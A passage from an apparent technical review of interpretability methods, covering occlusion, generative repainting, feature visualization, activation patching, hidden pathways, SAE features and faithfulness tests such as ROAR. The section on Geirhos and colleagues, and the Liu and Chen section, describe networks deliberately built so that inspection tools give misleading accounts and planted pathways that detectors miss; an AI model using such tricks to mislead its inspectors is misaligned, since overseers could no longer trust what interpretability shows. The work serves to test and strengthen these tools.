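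But the square also adds four straight edges, four corners and a colour to the picture. On a clear sky, it could activate a unit that detects vertical edges, and the map would then suggest that the sky had been lowering the unit's activation. The colour can cause the opposite mistake. If a unit responds to grey surfaces, a grey square over an elephant may leave the activation high, and the elephant would seem irrelevant. Blurring the region avoids hard edges, but few photographs contain such a blurred area.

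### Repainting the covered part

Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the grey square with pixels that fit the surroundings. Their method handles one small patch at a time:

1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the square of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw new contents for the patch from a normal distribution, given the 96 pixels of the border.
3. Do this ten times, run the network on each result and average its outputs.
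4. Subtract this average from the original output and assign the difference to all pixels in the patch.
5. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat. A pixel's final score is its average over all the patches that contained it.

This is conditional replacement that conditions only on the nearest pixels. For a hidden unit, Zintgraf and colleagues measure the effect as the plain difference in activation. They applied this to the channels of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. A channel is one filter's activations at all positions. They made a map for each position in a channel and averaged the maps. In a middle layer, one channel responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background.

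They compared this with marginal replacement, which fills the patch with pixels from the same place in other photographs. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the marginal maps also marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. This difference follows from the method, because when the border predicts the patch well, the new contents look like the old ones and the score is close to zero. A unit that detects clear sky would therefore seem not to respond to sky. BERT hides the effect of "United" in the same way when it restores the word. The conditional maps are easier to read, but the comparison doesn't show that they are more accurate.

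The method is also slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a normal distribution based on a small patch ignores the rest of the picture. It can continue a texture but can't predict that an eye belongs in the gap.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative network that had learned to complete damaged pictures. Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest part of a photograph that keeps the classifier confident when the generative network repaints everything else. Each pixel has a probability of being kept, which starts at one half. FIDO draws a random set of pixels to keep, repaints the others, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. For a unit, the activation could replace the classifier's score,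 and FIDO would then minimise

−*a*(repainted image) + λ · (number of original pixels kept)

where λ sets how strongly it prefers small regions. The final probabilities form the map, which takes about a minute to compute.

Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse, searching for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. This marked more scattered pixels unrelated to the object. They suspect the search is too easy, because there are many ways to make a classifier favour one of the other 999 classes.

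The table compares six ways of filling the removed pixels, using 50,000 photographs and two scores, both of which are better when lower. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the marked pixels fails to match a box that people drew around the object. The second score uses the photograph cropped to the box around the marked pixels and enlarged. It is the logarithm of the box's area minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the correct class, so it is low when a small box still contains enough to recognise the object.

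| Filling | Localisation error | Cropping score |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Simple generative network | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Strongest generative network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generative network had the best cropping score but the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps mark small, informative regions, whereas people draw boxes around whole objects. Localisation is a poor test of faithfulness, since a classifier may need only a bird's head to recognise the bird. A box that always covers the middle half of the picture had a localisation error of 46.9 per cent, almost as low as the best of the six fillings.

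The regions may also be small because the generative network fills in missing parts of the object. If it paints a plausible body next to a duck's head, the classifier stays confident without the original body. FIDO then needs to keep only the head, even if the classifier normally relies on both. The map therefore depends partly on what the generative network can restore. In a further test, Chang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. FIDO did best with the strongest generative network, but the same network had filled the gaps in the test. This advantage can't explain the whole result, because the simpler fillings that use the surrounding pixels also beat blur and random colours.

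### Black patches and missing patches

Plain patches do more damage to some types of network than to others. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and treats each one as a token, so the researchers could leave some squares out. For ResNet-50, they had to paint the squares black.

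As more squares turned black, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photograph showed. It often changed its prediction even when the least important squares were removed first. With a quarter of the image covered, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. The transformer usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class.

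Jain and colleagues then tested LIME on both networks. For ResNet-50, they computed the explanations with eight different colours replacing the missing squares. The explanations for any two colours agreed hardly more than random ones did. Covering the squares that LIME ranked highest also changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as covering random squares. The transformer's own explanations worked clearly better than random ones.

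These experiments measured the final prediction, but "crossword puzzle" is a reasonable label for a pattern of black squares, which suggests that units inside the network also responded to the pattern. As with masked words, a single sliding square should distort the results less than dozens of black ones.

Leaving out tokens works better for images than deleting words does for text, because each square is tagged with its original position, so removing some doesn't shift the rest. However, the remaining squares get more weight than before, as they do when attention is blocked in text. The most important limitation is that this method works only for transformers. Jain and colleagues largely removed the bias in ResNet-50 by training it on images with half the squares blacked out, but this produces a different network with different units.

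### Synthetic images and photographs

Researchers can also create an image from scratch to show what a unit detects, as with the stripes for the apparent baseball neuron. Supporters of this method, called feature visualization, hoped it would isolate the cause of the unit's response.

Two early experiments tested how much such images help people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants either synthetic images or photographs that strongly activated a channel, then asked them which of two new photographs would also activate it. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 65 per cent of the time with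 a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

Because the new images were all photographs, the test covered only natural data, where natural examples have an obvious advantage. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square over a different place, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right 60 per cent of the time without any examples and 66 to 68 per cent of the time with examples of any kind, so photographs and synthetic images helped about equally.

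Both experiments measure what people can learn from an image, and an accurate image may still be hard to read. In the second experiment, the right answer also depended partly on the plain square. If the square's edges or colour changed a unit's activation, someone who understood perfectly what the unit detects in photographs could still have chosen the wrong answer.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that synthetic images can be completely misleading. They altered a network so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization showed a doughnut. The altered unit combines a feather unit *F*, a doughnut unit *D* and a classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images:

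activation = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)) + max(0, *D* − *kE*)

With a large constant *k*, the second term is zero for photographs and the first is zero for synthetic images. When they altered every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Slack and colleagues had used the same trick against LIME and SHAP. As in their case, the result proves that such networks are possible but not that they are common.

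A second method needed no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

They also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images mostly along different paths from photographs of the same class. They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This is a serious objection if the account should be true to the data. The unit's response to a synthetic image is still a fact about the computation, so it remains relevant if the account should be true to the model, although photographs may never trigger that part of the computation.

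### Generated images that test a description

Newer methods change the image as strongly as feature visualization does but try to keep it realistic. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, guided by a text. To test a neuron on a real photograph, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the starting noise and the guidance with which the diffusion model reproduces the photograph.
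2. Run the network on the generated picture and record the neuron's activation.
3. Adjust the noise and the guidance to raise or lower the activation, with a penalty for changing the main object.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then compare the final picture with the original.

One neuron contributed to the class "fiddler crab", and earlier work had labelled it as responding to something other than the crab. Raising its activation added sand to the picture, and lowering it removed the sand. A similar neuron linked to "prairie chicken" added and removed dry grass in the same way. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in them changed a great deal. An earlier method, which adjusted pixels directly, reached higher activations, but its pictures contained mostly artificial patterns.

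Augustin and colleagues also generated pictures, without a starting photograph, for four neurons that all seemed to detect water. Each neuron responded most strongly to a particular kind of water and only weakly to the pictures made for the other three. The photographs that most activated each neuron might, on their own, have led to the same description for all four.

Still, the method was partly biased towards finding sand, because its penalty protects the crab and so it has to change the background. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that this would favour background changes even for a neuron that detects the crab. The neuron could also be detecting the sand's colour, texture or brightness. Some of the images generated without a starting photograph look realistic but activated a neuron more strongly than any training image, so they are outside the range of the data for that neuron.

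A diffusion model can also test a proposed description of a neuron. SIEVE, a method presented in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), first selects neurons that respond much more strongly to some photographs than to most others. For each neuron, it groups the photographs that activate it most strongly and matches each group to short descriptions. It then generates images from each description and calculates the activation rate, which is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of real photographs do.

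For one neuron in ResNet-18, the matching stage produced two candidate descriptions, small round whiskers and a curly dense coat. The activation rate was 0.26 for the whiskers and 0.98 for the coat, so SIEVE kept only the coat. The top photographs fitted both descriptions, so they alone could not have ruled out the whiskers.

In ResNet-50, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, against 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. But SIEVE discards descriptions with a rate below the initial average and then recalculates the average. Without this step the average was 73 per cent, so the step accounts for about half of SIEVE's lead. Some of the rest may come from leaving out neurons without a clear preference.

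A high rate also doesn't show that a description is precise. Most generated images of a curly dense coat probably show dogs, so a neuron that responds to any dog would pass the test. To check this, a researcher would need images of smooth-haired dogs and curly-haired sheep. A low rate may be due to the style of the images rather than a wrong description. On a network trained on satellite photographs, SIEVE's average rate fell to 75 per cent and CLIP-Dissect's to 43 per cent. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the generated images and real aerial views.

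### Units that respond to absence

All these tests look for something whose presence activates a unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied units that become more active when something is absent. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers its activation. Suppose a unit computes

activation = max(0, 4 · collie − 3 · Leonberger)

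where each term is 1 if that breed of dog is in the picture and 0 otherwise. In a photograph of both dogs, the activation is 1. Covering the Leonberger raises it to 4, so the map shows a negative value there. A researcher who plots only the size of each change would conclude that the unit detects Leonbergers.

In a photograph of the collie alone, the activation is already 4, and covering any part of the image with a square would not reveal that Leonbergers affect it. Realistic repainting wouldn't either, because a generative network would not normally fill the gap with a second dog. Patches from random photographs might contain a Leonberger, but if one in a thousand did, the average activation would fall by only 0.003.

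Hesse and colleagues therefore searched real photographs for the patches with the lowest activation for each channel and pasted them into a corner of the 100 photographs that activated the channel most. They also pasted in random patches as a control, because pasting any patch creates unnatural edges. In the convolutional network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 on the original photographs, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a lowest-activation patch. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The random patches lowered the activation by about a tenth, so the edges and the lost corner explain only a small part of the effect.

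The suppressing patches often showed classes similar to the one the channel helped recognise. One channel important for recognising Border Collies had its lowest activations on parts of Leonbergers. In ResNet-50, suppressing patches had a statistically significant effect on 2,036 of 2,048 channels. This high count is not very surprising, because the patches were those with the lowest activations in the whole collection, and the measure averages the activation over the image.

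Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression affects the network's prediction. Eight suppressing patches around the border changed ResNet-50's prediction in 84 per cent of photographs, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But the patches also contained evidence for other classes. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, suppressing patches changed the prediction in 8.2 per cent of photographs and random patches in 3.5 per cent. Suppression therefore changes some predictions, but most of the original changes depended on the patches raising activations.

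Neuroscientists face a similar choice of images when they study living brains. A visual neuron's receptive field describes where and how light excites or inhibits it. Researchers can estimate it from the neuron's responses to artificial stimuli, such as striped patterns, or to natural images, and the two estimates can differ. Researchers can compare them by checking how well each predicts the neuron's responses to new images. If those images are natural, as they were in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the test shows which estimate better describes natural vision but does not show which is closer to the underlying circuit.

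## Changing activations inside the network

Changing an input shows what turns a unit on, but not how the unit affects the rest of the network, such as by adding the name "John" to the output. To find that out, researchers keep the input fixed, set the unit's activation to another value and let the network finish its computation.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns against joining the results of the two kinds of test, because a word may not affect the output even if it affects a unit that does. In a well-known example from philosophy, a boulder rolling down a mountain causes a hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, a word might activate one unit that favours an answer and another that opposes it just as strongly, so that the two effects cancel.

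Changing earlier activations can also help explain what turns a unit on, if the researcher measures that unit instead of the network's output. Mueller did this for an SAE feature in a small model, Pythia-70M, that helps continue lists such as "1, 2, 3". The feature depended on earlier features for particular numbers, number lists and increasing sequences. An earlier analysis had measured only effects on the model's output and found nothing that fed into the feature.

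### Four kinds of replacement

Researchers mostly choose the new activation in one of four ways.

| Replacement | New activation | How natural the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Normal for an SAE feature, which is zero on most tokens, but possibly rare for a neuron |
| Mean | The unit's average over many texts | Possibly a value that never occurs |
| Resampled | The unit's activation on a random other text | A real value, but from an unrelated text |
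| Activation patching | The unit's activation on a chosen text, usually one that differs in a single respect | A real value from a similar text |

If a neuron has an activation of 0 on half of all tokens and 4 on the other half, for example, its mean is 2, which never occurs. Setting a neuron to zero can also mislead, because zero may be its typical value for a different topic. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of neurons, here meaning single entries of language models' internal vectors, on texts about different topics. Each neuron's activations for a topic clustered around a typical value, often with little overlap between topics. Suppose a neuron is usually near 2 on business news and near 0 on sport. Setting it to zero on a business article makes the article look more like sport, rather than removing information. When Haider and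 colleagues changed activations only within the range typical of one topic, the model's performance on other topics fell by up to 25 percentage points less than when they masked the whole neuron.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves the activations of one part of the model on this text, then substitutes them into the same part while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

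### States that natural inputs never produce

An activation value taken from a real input may still not fit the rest of the network's state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show this with two activations whose natural combinations fill a disc of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that such mixtures exist for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Patching an entire layer at every token avoids the problem, but it only reproduces the network's state on the text that supplied the activations, so it gives no information about a single unit.

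They found the same problem in practice with three common methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, and another replaces a layer's activations with an SAE's approximation. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction in the network's activation space along which swapping values changes the answer as intended. With all three, the changed activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

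Putting the network in an unnatural state is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input *h* by weights *W*, and *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so adding *v* doesn't change that layer's output. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a small circuit adds up the activations of three units, and a positive total means class A. Each class has two kinds of natural input. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the vector that feeds the three units.

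| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, changed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, changed | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The change works for both kinds of B, but for the first kind it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises class A.

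Grant and colleagues then move the changed vector to the closest mixture of natural A vectors. The total falls to 0, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. But the same correction reverses the result for the second kind of B, which had used only unit 1, a normal part of recognising A. In both cases the closest mixture is the average of the two natural A vectors, and the circuit doesn't classify this average as A, so an average of natural activations can be a poor standard of what is natural.

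An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network at first gives the expected answer for the changed input, but it assigns that input to a third class after a small change in context that would not affect a natural input.

To reduce such risks, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each changed vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the changed activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

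### An earlier dispute over a hidden pathway

Makelov and colleagues had already built a network in which a patch works through an unused pathway. It copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the signal, because *h*₁ doesn't affect the output and *h*₂ is always zero. We can patch from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 only along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The two inputs differ by 4 in *h*₁, so the patch adds 2 to both units. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the desired effect even though neither *h*₁ nor *h*₂ carries the signal on any natural input.

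They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The right next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction among one layer's neurons. Changing the activations along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but by only 13.5 per cent once they removed the part of the direction that the next step ignores. The same correction made little difference to a direction in the main stream of activations between layers, where the reduction fell from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

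Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". In their view, these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and natural activations often vary in directions that later steps ignore. They also applied the correction to *h*₃ in the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. The patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would also rule out the genuine direction. But that drop depends on leaving the corrected direction shorter than before. If it is rescaled to its original length, the output is 5 for both *h*₃ and the suspicious direction, so the test still doesn't distinguish them in this network.

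Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching along the neurons' direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a smaller shift still matters because several parts of the network usually contribute to an answer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the same title.

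### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so it is hard to test methods for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

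Each planted unit reads the network's state *x* at a later layer and computes

activation = max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*)

where *u* is a direction and *b* is slightly above the highest value of *u* · *x* on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the state further along *u* can activate it. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time, in four versions:

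- Silent: new units push the output towards one of the answers or a random word.
- Hijacked: the planted units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons, but each stays within its usual range, so that only the combination is unusual.

Across all models and settings, the researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions, including patching, adding average differences and several forms of DAS. After a successful intervention, they switched off the planted pathway. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

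They then tested whether various scores could identify these cases without using the pathways' locations. Two scores measured how unnatural the state was at the point of the intervention. One used its distance from the nearest natural state, and the other used its distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states (local PCA). Their own method forced every neuron in later layers back into the range it had on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. A variant first moved the later activations towards natural combinations.

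The table shows results for the pronoun task, using only successful interventions. Each number is the probability that a success through the wrong mechanism gets a higher score than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways.

| Model | Nearest natural state, visible | Later ranges, visible | Nearest natural state, in-range | Later ranges, in-range | Variant, in-range |
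|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Local PCA gave almost the same results as the nearest natural state. Both scores were below chance for every model, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway usually looked more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the verb task, the two distances ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

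A change that looks natural where the researcher makes it can therefore still lead to a wrong account of the network. However, among all interventions, including failed ones, the nearest-state score was somewhat better than chance at identifying those where a planted pathway supplied most of the model's preference.

The later-layer test did well on visible pathways in both tasks, partly because it is designed to detect the kind of unusual activity those pathways cause. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test. On in-range pathways, the variant helped on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, but no method was reliable on that model's pronoun task. Individual scores can also vary a lot. Some changed by up to 0.21 when Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setting on a different graphics processor.

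Searching for an intervention that works made the problem worse. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task with visible pathways present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In a restricted search, which kept DAS from using the directions that carried the real signal, it still changed the answer in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, mostly through planted pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the pathways' share of ordinary DAS successes from nearly all to under 5 per cent, but it did not solve the problem for the restricted search.

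Planted pathways can't show how common hidden pathways are in practice, so Liu and Chen also ran their test on the unmodified models. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended heavily on later neurons outside their usual range. The exception was the restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. When it excluded the one or four directions along which natural states vary most, about 30 per cent of its successes on the verb task and 12 to 14 per cent on the pronoun task depended heavily on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates for hidden pathways, because the true mechanism is unknown and later layers may compensate when the test changes their activations.

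The low numbers elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible, but at most 2.6 per cent when it stayed in range. The check also covers only neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention. The usual ranges come from two sets of similar prompts, so "natural" has a narrow meaning here. An ordinary sentence of another kind might activate a planted unit or take a neuron outside its recorded range.

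### Two findings about SAE features

Researchers often look for SAE features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then change those features to influence it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activations on natural prompts generally can't show what such a change will do. If two activations always change together on natural prompts, much as "Burkina" and "Faso" appear together in text, the data don't show what happens when only one of them changes. This limits correlations and every other statistic based only on natural activations.

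Someone with access to the network can settle the question by calculating the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. The expected effect of a small change Δ is Δ multiplied by the gradient. Guo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B by setting single features to zero. Where zeroing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for a linear model fitted to natural activations.

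Part of that gap comes from how they set up the comparison. The linear model used activations only at the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only earlier in the text, and they counted those predictions as wrong. The gradient predicted the effects of small changes almost perfectly, but for most features it failed when the change was five times the feature's highest observed activation.

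The other finding concerns TopK autoencoders, which keep only the features with the highest scores at each token. A small change in a score can therefore switch features completely on or off. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Their activations are 5.0, 3.0 and 0. If the last score rises by 0.2 to 3.1, the activations become 5.0, 0 and 3.1.

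Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on neighbouring layers. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next autoencoder kept in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, and lowering it by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 per cent. When the selection changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change in activations. In a pair of standard autoencoders, where activations approach zero gradually, that share was 5 per cent.

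Li's method for predicting which features would switch reduced the typical error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, they predicted the effect on its choice of verb less accurately than a method that ignored the switches. The features that switched implied a larger change in the model's activations than had actually occurred.

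### Consequences for changed inputs

Li's finding applies directly to input perturbation. Replacing a word changes the scores of many features, so a TopK feature can drop to zero because another feature now scores higher, even if its own score hardly changed. Researchers who test TopK features should therefore record each feature's score before selection as well as its activation.

Guo and colleagues' proof concerns a feature's effect on the output, so it doesn't undermine an input test used only to determine when the feature is active. But it does mean that a good account of when the feature is active may be a poor guide to the effects of changing it.

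Grant and colleagues' main worry is weaker for changed inputs. When someone types "granite except Tom", the network computes every later activation itself, so the resulting state is one that text can produce, whereas a patched activation may create a state that no text can. Some input methods can also create such states, such as replacing a word's vector with zeros, adding noise to it or blocking attention to it. Even typing the words doesn't guarantee normal processing, because odd text can activate rarely used pathways.

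Liu and Chen's detection rates don't apply to changes in the input, because they depend on pathways the researchers built and on changes made in the middle of the network. Their general warning is still relevant, since a plausible sentence can also change a unit's activation for a reason the researcher didn't intend. Their finding that optimisation steers interventions towards hidden pathways probably applies to inputs as well. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that images optimised to activate a unit mostly take different paths through the network than photographs do.

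A version of the later-layer test might help here. After replacing a word, a researcher could force the neurons between the input and the unit into their ranges on ordinary text and see whether the unit's activation changes. If it does, the unit's response to the new text depends on activations outside those ranges. Liu and Chen did not try this, and unusual combinations of in-range activations would probably be as hard to detect as they were in their experiments.

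## Measuring which account of a unit is more faithful

When masking and plausible substitutes give the same word different scores, a researcher needs a way to decide which score is more faithful. The usual test removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the activation falls. A companion test keeps only those words and removes the rest. Both tests require something to fill the gaps, so they also depend on a choice of perturbation distribution.

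### Tests that favour their own method

Suppose a unit fires on "States" after "United", and a little more strongly if "young" comes before "United". On "the young United States" its activation is 4.0. Masking "United" lowers it to 0.4, and masking "young" lowers it to 3.0.

As before, BERT puts "United" back with a probability of 0.99, so the average fall is only about 0.04. For "young", BERT substitutes words such as "modern", and the average fall is 0.8. BERT's substitutes therefore rank "young" first, whereas masking ranks "United" first. The table shows the effect of removing each explanation's top word.

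| Explanation made with | Top word | Fall when the test uses masks | Fall when the test uses BERT's substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | "United" | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| BERT's substitutes | "young" | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Each explanation wins its own test. With single words this is bound to happen, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the explanation.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods of explaining a BERT classifier of film reviews: deletion, input marginalization and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by padding all the other words. It showed that any of the three could be made to score best by changing the test.

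| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words using BERT | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

The reversal that Pham and colleagues found on film reviews also appeared on sentence pairs. It appeared again on the film reviews when RoBERTa supplied the words instead of BERT.

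Some tests avoid removal but have other flaws. Sarpong and Commey list one that checks whether the credits add up to the difference between the outputs on the original and reference inputs. Shapley values pass it by construction, whichever replacements they use. Comparing explanations with the words that people consider important is also flawed, because a model may reason differently from people. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about a document. When they left the questions blank, the model kept its original answer 64 per cent of the time, so a faithful explanation would often have to treat the question as unimportant.

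*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points to another source of unfairness. Some tests erase more of a word's vector the higher its score is, so they erase more of the text when an explanation gives many words high scores. The paper corrects for the expected loss of information, which makes the amount of damage comparable but doesn't settle what should replace the erased values.

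The choice of replacement values affects how well a removal test works. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes image networks designed so that the important pixels are known in advance. Removal tests agreed substantially less with the known answer when they used replacement values that were absent from the network's training. This supports using familiar replacements. They need not be plausible, since even a mask becomes familiar once the network has been fine-tuned on masked inputs.

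### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the replacements familiar by training on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top share, for instance half, with the average colour.
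3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the changed test images. The lower it is, the better the explanation.

In the ROAR study, replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut a network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. When the network was retrained on the altered photographs, accuracy fell only to 63.53 per cent. Most of the first fall therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the pictures, not from lost information. When tested with retraining, three popular gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

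Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different network, so it may use pixels that the original did not use. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give a small counterexample in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Two inputs are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. An explanation that reflects what each model uses ranks the first input highest for half of the models and the second for the other half. After the top-ranked input is removed, a retrained model can still reach 75 per cent accuracy. An explanation that always ranks the first input highest, whatever the model, lowers this to 50 per cent and so gets a better score.

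They found the same problem in photographs. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. One reason is that ROAR removes whole regions when the explanation is blurred. On photographs of birds, removing half of each image as scattered random pixels left accuracy at 71 per cent, whereas removing one random rectangle of the same area left it at 28 per cent.

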